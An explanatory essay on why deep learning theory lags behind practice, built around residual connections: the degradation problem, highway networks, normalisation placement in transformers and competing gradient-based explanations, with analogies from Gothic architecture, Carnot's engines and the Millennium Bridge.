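# Why deep learning lacks good theory: residual connections and other techniques that work without an agreed explanation

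## Deep networks and what a theory of them would do

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that uses neural networks. A neural network is a large formula whose numbers a computer adjusts, a little at a time, until the formula does well on a set of examples. "Deep" refers to the many stages, or layers, that the input passes through. Today's language models and image recognition systems all use deep learning.

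The theory of deep learning lags well behind the practice, even though the people who train a network know every equation involved and can read off every number that training produces. They found most of their methods by trial and error. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about theory, but they concede in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that it plays little part in daily practice. The best-known method without an agreed explanation is the residual connection, which made very deep networks trainable by adding each block's input to its output.

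### A network with four weights

A very small network is enough to introduce the vocabulary. It takes in one number, x, and computes

h₁ = max(0, w₁x)
h₂ = max(0, w₂x)
y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂

The four adjustable numbers w₁, w₂, v₁ and v₂ are the weights. A layer is one stage of the calculation. Here the first layer produces h₁ and h₂, and the second combines them into the output y. Width is the number of units in a layer (two, in the first layer) and depth is the number of layers (also two). The operation max(0, ·), which replaces negative numbers with zero, is an activation function. Without it, the network would reduce to a single multiplication, (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂)x, which one layer could do alone.

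Choosing the weights' starting values is called initialisation, and developers normally draw them at random. Suppose the draw gives w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = −0.3, v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0.8, and the first training example pairs the input x = 2 with the correct answer 3. Then h₁ = 1. The second unit's value before activation is −0.6, so the activation function sets h₂ to 0. The output is y = 1, which is too low by 2. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. If we use the squared error, the loss is (1 − 3)² = 4.

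To lower the loss, training uses the gradient, a list of slopes that give the change in the loss for a small change in each weight. Backpropagation computes these slopes, starting at the output and working backwards. The slope of the loss with respect to y is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. Since v₁ multiplies h₁, which is 1, the slope for v₁ is −4 × 1 = −4. The calculation then goes back one layer to w₁. Since y rises by v₁ = 1 for each unit of h₁, and h₁ rises by x = 2 for each unit of w₁, the slope for w₁ is −4 × 1 × 2 = −8. The slopes for w₂ and v₂ are zero because the second unit is switched off, so a small change in either weight doesn't change the output.

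A gradient step subtracts from each weight its slope times a small constant, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, w₁ goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and v₁ from 1 to 1.2. The output becomes 2.16 and the loss drops from 4 to about 0.71. Training repeats this step over many examples. With a learning rate of 0.2, the same step overshoots, and the output jumps to 7.56 and the loss rises to about 20.8. Initialisation can also prevent learning. If w₁ and w₂ had both started negative, both units would be off and all four slopes would be zero, so no learning rate would help with this example.

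Suppose training continues until the output at x = 2 is exactly 3. The training error, which is the error on the examples used to adjust the weights, is then zero. For positive inputs, this network now computes 1.5 times x. If the rule behind the data was "add one", the right answer at x = 4 is 5, but the network gives 6. The error on examples held back from training is the test error, and a network generalises if its test error is low. Many networks fit their training data perfectly, so a theory has to explain both why training finds weights that fit and why those weights work on other data.

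Language models follow the same recipe with more parts. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote the complete training algorithm for a small one in a single short file, *microgpt.py* (2026), using only Python's standard library. The model has 4,192 weights and learns to invent human names, one letter at a time. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next letter. The file sets the spread of the random starting weights to 0.08, starts the learning rate at 0.01, and makes one layer in each block four times as wide as its input. Settings like these, which the developer picks and training does not change, are called hyperparameters. The file does not derive their values, which are used because they work.

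### Four jobs for a theory

People who complain that deep learning has no theory can mean different things. A theory might guarantee a result, explain a known result, predict a new one, or prescribe a design. The history of bridges, buildings and steam engines suggests that a theory can do some of these without the others.

A prescription is a rule that tells a builder what to build. Gothic master builders sized walls and buttresses from the span of the vault. One late Gothic manual set the wall thickness at a tenth of the span and the buttresses at three times that, while other rules of the period put the depth of a buttress at roughly a quarter of the span. Huerta (2006) points out in *Galileo was Wrong* that engineers applied a scientific theory of structures to buildings only in the nineteenth century, so the cathedrals were built without one.

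Galileo, the first scientist to take up the question, told the builders they were mistaken. He argued in 1638 that if a structure keeps its proportions as it grows, its weight rises with the cube of its size and its strength only with the square, so large buildings need proportionally thicker parts. This is correct for beams, but it doesn't matter for masonry arches at the sizes people build, because the stone in them is nowhere near its breaking point. Huerta gives a mean stress of 1.7 newtons per square millimetre for the main piers of St Peter's in Rome, whereas a medium sandstone crushes at about 20. Arches fall because of instability, which depends on their shape and not their size, so the old rules of proportion were sound. Many historians nonetheless sided with Galileo and dismissed the rules as unscientific, even though the rules guarded against instability and his theory was about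 the strength of the material.

A guarantee is a proof that, under stated assumptions, a result must hold. One example is the Safe Theorem, which the engineer Jacques Heyman applied to masonry arches in 1966. It assumes that the stone never crushes, that the joints have no strength in tension, and that the blocks do not slide. The weight of the blocks travels down through the arch along a path called the line of thrust. If an engineer can draw even one such line that balances the loads and stays inside the stone, the arch will stand. A reasonably thick arch has room for infinitely many of these lines, and the engineer can know that it is safe without knowing which one the real forces follow.

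Much of the mathematics of deep learning has this form. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the subject, describes the usual pattern, which is to assume a particular regime, such as very wide layers or smooth data, and then deduce a guarantee or an obstruction. Approximation theory, for example, shows how close a given class of networks can come to a target function, but not how training would find the right weights. Such theorems are true and worth having, but a proof that good weights exist is little help to a developer whose deep network fails to train.

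A theory can also provide a guarantee when its picture of the world is wrong. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot observed, in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*, that steam engines worked well although "their theory is very little understood", and that people were improving them almost by chance. He asked whether there was a limit to the work an engine could get from a given quantity of heat. His argument imagines an ideal engine that can run in reverse, using work to carry heat from the cold side back to the hot side. If another engine got more work out of the same heat, part of that work could drive the ideal engine backwards and restore the starting conditions. The rest would be an endless supply of work from nothing, which Carnot took to be impossible. So no engine can get more work from the same heat than the reversible one. Norton (2022), in *How Analogy Helped Create the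 New Science of Thermodynamics*, stresses how general this result is. The limit depends on the temperatures of the heat source and the sink, and is the same whether the engine runs on steam, alcohol or mercury. Carnot thought of heat as caloric, a fluid that passes through the engine without being used up. No such fluid exists, but the limit still holds. According to *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025), Rudolf Clausius later used Carnot's principle to define entropy and state the second law of thermodynamics.

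Hindsight explanation, which comes after the event, is the easiest of the four to get and the hardest to check. London's Millennium Bridge opened on 10 June 2000 and swayed sideways under the crowd. *The London Millennium Footbridge* (Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2001) describes the research that followed and the resulting retrofit. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, in the engineering magazine Ingenia, attributes the movement to "synchronous lateral excitation". In the popular version, the walkers fell into step with one another and so pushed the bridge in unison. Engineers added dampers, the swaying stopped, and the story went into textbooks as a standard example of synchronisation.

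It was probably wrong. In *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021) reviewed reports from about 30 bridges and found very little evidence of people walking in step before the swaying began. On the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, a crowd set off two sideways vibrations at once, and neither matched the average walking pace. The researchers' alternative explanation doesn't require walkers to coordinate. When two walkers push sideways on the deck equally hard in opposite directions, the pushes cancel. If the deck then shifts slightly to the left, one walker's leg becomes more upright and pushes sideways less, while the other's leans further and pushes more. This leaves a small force in the direction the deck was already moving. On average, each walker therefore reduces the bridge's damping, its natural tendency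 to come to rest.

The dampers would have worked under either explanation, so their success could not show which was right. Deep learning has the same problem, because the evidence offered for an explanation of a technique is usually that the technique works.

An advance prediction is a quantitative statement that someone makes first and checks afterwards. Belykh and colleagues supply one for bridges. If c₀ is the bridge's own damping and σ is the average amount that each walker contributes, then N walkers bring the total to c₀ + Nσ. Since σ is usually negative, the total reaches zero at the critical number

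N = −c₀/σ

and beyond it any small sway grows. A bridge with a hundred times as much damping as one walker removes will hold steady up to about the hundredth walker. The group tested the formula on three different simulations of walkers on a moving deck. An engineer can use it without knowing why people walk as they do, provided that someone has measured σ, and the consultants who repaired the Millennium Bridge had already found that each pedestrian reduced its damping. Prediction of this kind gets by with very little explanation.

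Carnot thought heat engines would have a complete theory only when physics could predict all the effects of heat on any body. Deep learning is a long way from having such a theory. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) treats prediction and explanation as separate achievements and finds little of either in the field. According to Nguyen, most successful results in deep learning come from exploratory experiments, and comparatively few confirm a prediction that anyone had written down. Reliable operation is a third achievement, and it depends largely on testing rather than understanding. Simon and colleagues want a theory that predicts the average case accurately, even if that means giving up proofs about the worst case.

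For years, engineers have used residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, but researchers still disagree about why they work. Some critics hold that deep learning's successes lack a good explanation even in hindsight.

### Why knowing the equations is not enough

The same puzzles arise in small published networks that anyone can download and run, so the main obstacle to a theory can't be that companies keep the details of their largest models secret.

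Simon and colleagues list everything that goes into a deep learning system. There is the architecture, which is the formula for the network; the data; the task, expressed as a loss; and the learning rule, together with the initialisation and the hyperparameters. In its simplest form the learning rule is the gradient step from the four-weight example, written for all the weights at once:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

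Here θₜ is the full list of weights after t steps, η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. All of this is explicit and measurable, since a researcher can record every weight, activation and gradient at every step. The equations of motion are in the code, whereas astronomers had to infer the laws of planetary motion from observations. Nguyen adds that a neural network is itself a mathematical object, so there is no gap between the mathematical model and the material object, as there may be in physics. Nobody is wrong about what a network is made of in the way that Carnot was wrong about what heat is.

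Simon and colleagues see the trouble in how these parts interact, because the resulting dynamics are nonlinear, coupled and high-dimensional. The four-weight network already shows the first two. In the successful gradient step, changing w₁ alone would have raised the output by 0.8, and changing v₁ alone would have raised it by 0.2. Changing both raised it by 1.16, more than the sum of the two, because the weights are coupled. They multiply each other, so the effect of one depends on the value of the other. The second unit shows nonlinearity, since it was off and would stay off until a weight or an input changed sign. High dimension comes from the number of weights. Karpathy's toy has about 8.8 million pairs of weights that might interact, and the largest models have billions or trillions of weights. Each step also changes the gradient on which the next step depends.

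The data also make a theory harder to build. No one can write down a formula that separates photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and a theory of what a network learns from them presumably has to describe some of the structure that makes them separable. Theorists often replace real data with something simple enough to analyse. Their results are then exact for the simple case, and experiments are needed to find out how far they apply to real data.

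Nguyen points to another difficulty, which is one reason so many techniques have several rival explanations. In a mature science, researchers usually know which level a question belongs to. A biologist, for example, generally knows whether a question about the body is about cells or molecules. In deep learning it is often unclear whether a behaviour comes from individual units, the way layers combine, the learning rule or the data. Several explanations at different levels can then fit the same observation, and most of them are proposed only after the observation has been made.

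Researchers can train a network twice, from the same starting weights and on the same data, once with a component and once without it, and compare every gradient during training. The engineers of the Millennium Bridge lacked this advantage, because they could not rebuild the bridge without one part and send the same crowd across it.

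## Residual connections and the problem they solved

A residual connection, also called a skip connection, runs around a block, which is a short stack of layers, usually two or three. If x is the list of numbers that enters the block and f(x) is what its layers compute from x, the block outputs

y = x + f(x)

where an ordinary block would output f(x) alone. The part f(x) is the residual branch, and a deep network with no residual connections is a plain network. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced the block in this form. The name refers to what is left for the layers to do. If the ideal output is H(x), they only have to supply the difference, or residual, H(x) − x.

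For example, a block might have the input x = (2, 1) and a branch of two layers. The first layer has the weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so it computes 2 − 1 = 1 and −2 + 1 = −1, and the activation function turns these into (1, 0). The second layer has the weights (0.1, 0.3) and (−0.2, 0.4), which gives f(x) = (0.1, −0.2). A plain block would output f(x), which is very different from the input. The residual block adds x to f(x) and outputs (2.1, 0.8), which is the input with a small correction.

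If every weight in the second layer is zero, the residual block outputs exactly its input, (2, 1), while the plain block outputs (0, 0). A plain block can also copy its input, but only if its weights reach particular values. For example, it copies x if the weight matrices in both layers have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, provided that no entry of x is negative.

The addition has no weights of its own and takes almost no computation, but it requires x and f(x) to have the same length. At the few places where a network changes that length, He and colleagues either padded x with zeros or multiplied it by a learned matrix.

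### The degradation problem

By 2014, researchers in image recognition knew that deeper networks did better, at least up to a point. In *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost*, He and Sun (2014) added layers beyond that point. They trained a network with nine convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Then they added 2, 4, 6 or 8 layers and changed nothing else. The top-5 error is the share of images for which the right category is not among the network's five best guesses. It fell from 13.9% to 13.6% with two added layers and 13.4% with four, then rose to 13.5% with six and 13.6% with eight.

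These differences are small, and the deepest network still beat the original. But He and Sun also found that the training error clearly rose when the test error began to rise. That rules out overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones, because an overfitted network has a low training error.

The degradation problem is that adding layers to a plain network can raise its error even on the training data. Kaiming He and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten categories. A plain network with 56 layers had a higher training error than one with 20, and at 110 layers the error stayed above 60%.

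The result is puzzling because a 56-layer network can match the trained 20-layer one. If we copy the 20 trained layers into the deeper network and set the 36 extra layers to the identity, so that each outputs exactly what it receives, the two networks compute the same function and have the same training error. Other settings of the deeper network's weights are presumably better still, but training found none even this good. Like the theorems of approximation theory, the construction shows that good weights exist but not that training will find them.

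### Residual networks with 18 to 1,202 layers

For their main comparison, He and colleagues trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, then trained residual versions with a connection around each pair of layers. Each residual network had the same depth, width and number of weights as its plain counterpart, so the added connections were the only difference. The table gives the top-1 error, the share of 50,000 held-back images for which the network's top-ranked label was wrong.

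| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Going from 18 to 34 layers made the plain network worse and the residual network almost three percentage points better. Training error followed the same pattern, with the 34-layer plain network having a higher error than the 18-layer one throughout training. At 18 layers, the residual connections made almost no difference to the final accuracy, though the residual network learned faster. So however residual connections work, they matter much more in deep networks.

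He and colleagues then trained networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers, and the top-1 error fell to 22.85%, 21.75% and 21.43%. The step from 34 to 50 layers also changed each block from two layers to three, so the improvement from 50 to 152 layers is the fairest evidence here that depth helped. The 152-layer network needed 11.3 billion multiplications and additions per image, fewer than the 19.6 billion of VGG-19, a leading 19-layer network from the previous year. An ensemble that combined the predictions of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%.

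On CIFAR-10 the group trained much deeper networks. Test error fell from 8.75% at 20 layers to 6.97% at 56 and 6.43% at 110 (the best of five runs). The connections let even a 1,202-layer network train without difficulty, to a training error below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%, worse than at 110 layers. He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, since the network had 19.4 million weights and only 50,000 training images.

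### What He and colleagues offered as the reason

Kaiming He and colleagues hypothesized that a residual is easier to learn than a whole function. If the best function for a block is closer to the identity than to zero, a block that starts from the identity needs to learn only a small correction, while a plain block has to learn the entire function, including the part that copies the input. They called this preconditioning, a term from numerical mathematics for restating a problem so that a solver can handle it more easily. They thought the identity itself was unlikely to be the best function for any real block.

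As evidence, they measured how much the outputs of each layer varied in trained networks. Residual branches generally produced smaller outputs than the corresponding plain layers, and the outputs were even smaller in deeper residual networks. This fits the hypothesis but is a weak test of it, because a plain layer carries the whole signal while a residual branch carries only the change. We would therefore expect the branches to have smaller outputs whatever made the networks easier to train.

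Vanishing gradients were the obvious alternative explanation. Backpropagation multiplies slopes layer by layer, and in a deep network the product can shrink almost to nothing, leaving the early layers with no useful signal. Kaiming He and colleagues judged this "unlikely" to be the cause of their plain networks' trouble. Those networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values to a standard size and so kept the forward signal from shrinking to nothing. The group also checked the gradients going backward and found that they had "healthy norms", meaning reasonable overall sizes. The 34-layer plain network also learned a good deal, reaching a top-5 error of 10.02%.

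He and colleagues conjectured instead that deep plain networks may have "exponentially low convergence rates", meaning that the number of steps needed to bring the error down might grow exponentially with depth. They tried training for three times as long, and the degradation remained. This is evidence against a modest slowdown, but tripling the training time can hardly test for an exponential one. They left the cause to future work, so the paper that made residual connections standard did not explain why deep plain networks are hard to train.

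### The LSTM, highway networks and the dispute over credit

Networks that carry information forward by addition are older than 2015. The long short-term memory, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber developed in the 1990s, reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory cell. At each step it adds to the cell instead of computing its contents afresh:

new memory = old memory + gate × new content

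A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its current input. A 1999 version of the LSTM network also put a gate on the old memory, which let the network forget it.

In May 2015, seven months before the residual paper, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, applied the same idea to the layers of a deep network. Their layer computes

y = T(x) · H(x) + (1 − T(x)) · x

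Here H(x) is what a plain layer would output and T(x) is a gate. The layer copies its input when T is 0 and acts as a plain layer when T is 1. The developer gives the gate a negative bias, a constant added inside it, so that the layer starts out mostly copying. A bias of −3 on its own puts T at about 0.05, which makes the initial output roughly 95% input.

Srivastava and colleagues trained plain and highway networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after a random search for good hyperparameters for each type. The plain networks became much worse with depth, but the highway networks did not. The 100-layer highway network had a final training error about a tenth of the 10-layer highway network's, but this was only about as low as the 10-layer plain network's. The experiment showed that gradient descent could train a very deep network, but gave little sign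 that the extra depth helped on this task.

Kaiming He and colleagues described highway networks as concurrent work that differed from theirs in two ways. A gate in a highway network can close and cut off the shortcut, whereas a residual connection is always open. Highway networks had also not shown gains in accuracy from extreme depth, such as more than 100 layers. Schmidhuber has continued to raise the question of who deserves credit, and in *Who invented deep residual learning?* (2025) he gives a timeline of the idea and points out that the residual paper has become the most cited scientific article of the century.

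The algebra partly supports both sides. Srivastava and colleagues first wrote their layer with two gates, T on the transformed signal and C on the copied one, and a residual block is the special case in which both equal 1. But the networks they trained set C to 1 − T, so the two gates could never both be 1. A fair account would credit Schmidhuber's group with the earlier additive shortcuts and the first report of the 100-layer highway networks, and He's group with dropping the gates and showing on ImageNet that depth then improves accuracy.

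### Scaled, gated and pure shortcuts

Whether dropping the gates mattered is a question for experiment. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, began with some arithmetic. If every block adds its branch to an untouched input, then after L blocks the network holds

x_L = x₀ + f₀(x₀) + f₁(x₁) + … + f_{L−1}(x_{L−1})

and the original input x₀ is still there at full strength. Suppose instead that each shortcut multiplies its input by a constant λ. Then x₀ arrives multiplied by λ^L. With λ = 0.5 and 54 blocks, that factor is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. The same factor applies to the part of the gradient that travels back along the shortcuts.

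The group then trained a 110-layer network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, changing only the shortcuts, and took the median of five runs. They counted any test error above 20% as a failure.

| What the shortcut does | Test error |
|---|---|
| Passes the input unchanged | 6.61% |
| Halves the input; the branch is unchanged | failed |
| Halves the input; the branch is halved too | 12.35% |
| Highway-style gates, at the best starting bias | 8.70% |
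| Gate on the shortcut only, starting half open | 12.86% |
| Gate on the shortcut only, starting almost fully open | 6.91% |
| Multiplies the input by a learned matrix (1×1 convolution) | 12.22% |
| Sets a random half of the input to zero (dropout) | failed |

The pure identity shortcut performed best, and He and colleagues concluded that the path from input to output should be as free of other operations as possible. They also argued, much as in the copying construction, that networks with gates or learned matrices on their shortcuts can compute whatever the ordinary residual network computes, because a gate can stay fully open and a learned matrix can become the identity matrix. Since these networks still had higher training error, the trouble must lie in optimisation, the search for good weights, and not in what the networks can represent. Learned matrices had seemed slightly beneficial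 in the 34-layer ImageNet network and became harmful only at greater depth.

The arithmetic only partly explains the table. Halving the input gives a factor of 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ whether or not the branch is also halved, yet one of those networks failed and the other reached 12.35%. The gated results also depend heavily on the starting bias. Changing only that bias took the shortcut-only gate from 12.86% to 6.91%, close to the result for the pure identity. Srivastava has since disputed the conclusion about gates. In his code repository, *Weighted Skip Connections are Not Harmful for Deep Nets*, posted under the name flukeskywalker, he repeats the comparison of 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and blames "design mistakes" in the 2016 paper. The safer reading of the table is that a very deep network trains well if its shortcuts start close to the identity, and the table is poor evidence that gates themselves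 are harmful.

Another result from the 2016 paper later mattered for language models. In the original block, an activation function came after the addition, so the shortcut's signal also passed through it before reaching the next block. He and colleagues moved the activation function and the batch normalisation to the start of the residual branch, which left only additions on the main path. This reduced test error only slightly at 110 layers, from 6.61% to 6.37%, but at 1,001 layers it reduced the error from 7.61% to 4.92%, lower than that of any shallower network in the comparison. The move did not change the number of weights, so size alone cannot explain why the original design did poorly at that depth. Putting batch normalisation directly after the addition raised the 110-layer network's error from 6.61% to 8.17%.

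### The residual stream in transformers

The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the architecture behind today's language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. It then alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Each of these layers is a residual branch.

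In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, the stream for a token is its embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, which is the formula for x_L. They trace the design back to highway networks and LSTMs, and think of the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer reads from it and adds its result back, and whatever a layer has written stays there until a later layer cancels it. They saw hints that some components cancel information this way, by reading it and writing out its negative. Space in the stream is probably scarce, because a typical feed-forward layer has four times as many units as the stream has entries. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, 100 times as many units have written to the stream as it has entries.

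A sum of many terms can also grow large, so transformers include normalisation layers that bring values back to a standard size. There are two usual places for them:

Post-Norm: y = Norm(x + f(x))
Pre-Norm: y = x + f(Norm(x))

The block from the start of the section shows the difference when Norm is RMSNorm, which divides a list of numbers by its root mean square. Post-Norm divides the sum (2.1, 0.8) by 1.59 to give (1.32, 0.50), so it shrinks the original input along with the correction. Pre-Norm normalises only the copy of x that goes into the branch. The branch receives (1.26, 0.63) and returns (0.06, −0.13), which the block adds to the unscaled input (2, 1) to give (2.06, 0.87). Over many layers, Post-Norm repeatedly rescales the early contributions, much like the scaled shortcuts of 2016.

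The original transformer used Post-Norm, and training it well required warm-up, a phase in which the learning rate starts very small and rises gradually. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of warm-up on German-to-English translation. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, the Post-Norm model scored about 34 with warm-up and 8.45 without it. Pre-Norm models trained without warm-up reached results comparable to the higher score, and their loss fell faster.

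Early evidence for Pre-Norm was mixed. In 2019 Toan Nguyen and Julian Salazar preferred it in most settings but found Post-Norm better for translation between languages with plenty of training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) tested over 1,100 hyperparameter settings for Post-Norm and 384 for Pre-Norm, in models of 4 million to 134 million weights, and found Post-Norm consistently harder to tune. This supports Pre-Norm as the practical choice, although being easier to tune does not mean that it can reach better results.

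Pre-Norm has become the standard in large language models, as even *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), which favours Post-Norm, acknowledges. Its known drawback, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains, is that each layer's share of the stream shrinks with depth, because the stream grows while each layer's output is added with a fixed weight of one. *KiteNorm* (2026) connects such limitations with renewed interest in Post-Norm. Some developers have begun to alter the sum itself. According to *GHC* (2026), several recent large models carry parallel residual streams. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an 80-billion-weight language model, describes replacing the plain sum with a weighted one, in which the model learns how much of each earlier output to use.

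## Residual connections as a way to preserve gradients

The most common explanation of residual connections is that they keep the gradient from vanishing as it passes back through a deep network. Kaiming He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause of the degradation problem, but the explanation has lasted, partly because researchers have refined it. Later versions cover both the gradient's size and how much useful information it still carries when it reaches the early layers.

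### The size of the gradient

A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes, with one entry for each pair of an output and an input. The Jacobian of a whole network is the product of the Jacobians of its parts. If J₁, …, J_L are the Jacobians of L blocks without their residual connections, then the input–output Jacobian is

plain network: J_L · … · J₂ · J₁
residual network: (I + J_L) · … · (I + J₂) · (I + J₁)

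where I is the identity matrix, which comes from the path that copies the input. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient at the output by this product, so the product determines what reaches the earliest layers.

Suppose each block takes one number and outputs one number, so its Jacobian is a single slope. In a plain network of 50 blocks with slope 0.9, the product of the slopes is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so the gradient vanishes, with only half a percent of it reaching the input. With slope 0.1, the product is 10⁻⁵⁰. Adding residual connections to the blocks with slope 0.1 changes each slope to 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and the product becomes about 117. The identity path keeps the gradient from vanishing, but the gradient now explodes, growing exponentially with depth.

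Slopes can also be negative. A branch with slope −0.1 gives a factor of 0.9, so 50 such branches bring the product back down to 0.005. If half the branches have slope 0.1 and half −0.1, the product is about 0.78, which is harmless. Residual connections therefore preserve the gradient best when the branches are weak and their effects roughly cancel.

Accounts of the subject often overlook this. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) offers a proof that the product cannot vanish, on the ground that "each factor is at least the identity". A branch with slope −1 gives a factor of zero, so the proof fails. He and colleagues had put the point more carefully in 2016. They wrote the gradient at any block as

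gradient at the output × (1 + slope of the sum of all later branches)

and observed that it disappears only if the second term is −1. That is unlikely to happen for every example in a batch at once, and the 1 remains however small the weights become. Their argument makes vanishing improbable, but it does not limit explosion.

Borkar (2026), in *Exploding and vanishing gradients in deep neural networks*, tries to state the benefit of residual connections precisely for networks of unlimited depth. He uses Lyapunov exponents, which measure the average growth rate per layer, and concludes that residual connections bring these rates closer to those of the identity. His model requires smooth activation functions, which excludes the standard ReLU, max(0, ·). The conclusion also has exceptions. If every block has slope 1, a plain network preserves the gradient perfectly, and adding residual connections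 doubles it at every block.

### Plain networks with batch normalisation

The 34-layer plain network of 2015 degraded even though it used batch normalisation, which should have fixed any problem with gradient size, and He and colleagues had found its gradients healthy. This suggests that gradient size was not the whole problem. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) accordingly lists the degradation problem separately from vanishing and exploding gradients.

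This is strong evidence against vanishing gradients as the cause, but weaker evidence against exploding ones. In *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) proved that batch normalisation itself makes the gradient explode in very wide, fully connected plain networks with random weights. With ReLU and large batches, the squared size of the gradient grows by a factor of π/(π − 1), about 1.467, per layer. Over 34 such layers the gradient would become about 675 times larger. Changing the spread of the initial weights doesn't affect this growth, and a more nearly linear activation function only slows it. Batch normalisation makes each output depend on the whole batch, and Yang and colleagues showed that two almost identical batches grow steadily less alike as they pass through the layers. Small changes in the input therefore produce large changes in the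 output, which means the gradients are large.

He and colleagues could have seen healthy gradients if they checked only after training had begun. Yang and colleagues also found that a single training step made gradient sizes much more even across layers, which could have hidden the initial explosion. The figure of 675 is only a rough guide, because Yang and colleagues' theory is about fully connected networks and the 2015 networks were convolutional.

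Philipp, Song and Carbonell, in *Gradients explode*, likewise reported that exploding gradients persist in several popular plain architectures despite batch normalisation, and limit how deep these networks can be and still train. They found much smaller gradients in residual networks. However, Meterez, Joudaki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Training Without Depth Limits*, constructed a batch-normalised plain network with linear activations whose gradients provably stay bounded at any depth. Their experiments extended the idea to some nonlinear activations.

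Gradient size can still explain why the batch-normalised plain network does badly if the cause is exploding gradients at the start of training. That explanation also needs a reason why the network still does badly after the gradient sizes have evened out.

### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, proposed that similar inputs stop having similar gradients in deep plain networks. To isolate the effect, they built networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units per layer, left the weights random, and measured the slope of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slope changed gradually with the input, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, so the slope at one input was almost useless for predicting the slope at the next. The pattern for a 50-layer residual network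 was between these two.

Training relies on this agreement. Each step averages the gradients of many examples, and if these point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel. The average can then be mostly noise even when every individual gradient has a reasonable size. Momentum, a common refinement that carries part of the previous step into the next, also relies on the gradient changing gradually.

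The rate at which the correlation between gradients for two different inputs decays follows from counting the units that are on. A common initialisation gives the weights a variance of 2/N, where N is the number of units in a layer. For one input, about half the units are on, so each layer multiplies the average squared slope by 2 × ½ = 1. For two different inputs, only about a quarter of the units are on for both, so each layer multiplies the average product of the two slopes by 2 × ¼ = ½. The correlation therefore falls as (½)^L after L layers. A residual connection adds 1 to both factors, making them 2 and 3/2, so the correlation falls as (¾)^L.

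This calculation fits poorly with the simple explanation. With this initialisation and no normalisation, the plain network keeps its gradients at a constant size, while the residual network doubles their average square at every block. Judged by size alone, the plain network is better. Residual connections preserve correlation better, but it still decays exponentially, as (¾)^L, and falls below a millionth after 50 blocks.

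Batch normalisation helps preserve the correlation in residual networks but reduces it in deep plain ones. When Balduzzi and colleagues put batch normalisation in the residual branches, the correlation fell only about as fast as 1/√L. At 100 layers they predict a correlation of about 0.1, or 0.7 if the branches are also multiplied by 0.1. In deep plain networks without batch normalisation, many units are either on for every input, and so behave linearly, or off for every input, and so do nothing. Batch normalisation switches most of them on for about half the inputs, roughly at random, which uses the units more fully but destroys the similarity between neighbouring inputs. Shattering thus explains why some plain networks still degrade with batch normalisation, even though their gradients neither vanish nor explode.

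Balduzzi and colleagues checked the pattern in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images, where the gradients of a 50-layer plain network lost structure that a residual network of the same depth kept. They also tried to remove shattering without residual connections. Their "looks linear" initialisation pairs max(0, x) with max(0, −x) and gives them equal and opposite weights, so the network initially computes a linear function, whose slope is the same everywhere. Networks of up to 198 layers with this initialisation performed about as well as residual networks, while plain ReLU networks of that depth with ordinary initialisation did worse than a linear classifier.

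The researchers took this as confirmation of the shattering explanation. But they also started the network with orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a signal without stretching it. A linear network with orthogonal weights has nearly ideal gradients by any of the standards in this debate. Its success therefore shows that bad gradients at the start are a large part of the problem, but not that shattering is what makes them bad.

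### Batch normalisation and weak branches

Normalisation accounts for much of the depth at which residual networks can train. According to earlier work cited in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (De and Smith, 2020), residual connections alone only about double the trainable depth of a network. De and Smith found that normalisation also weakens the residual branches.

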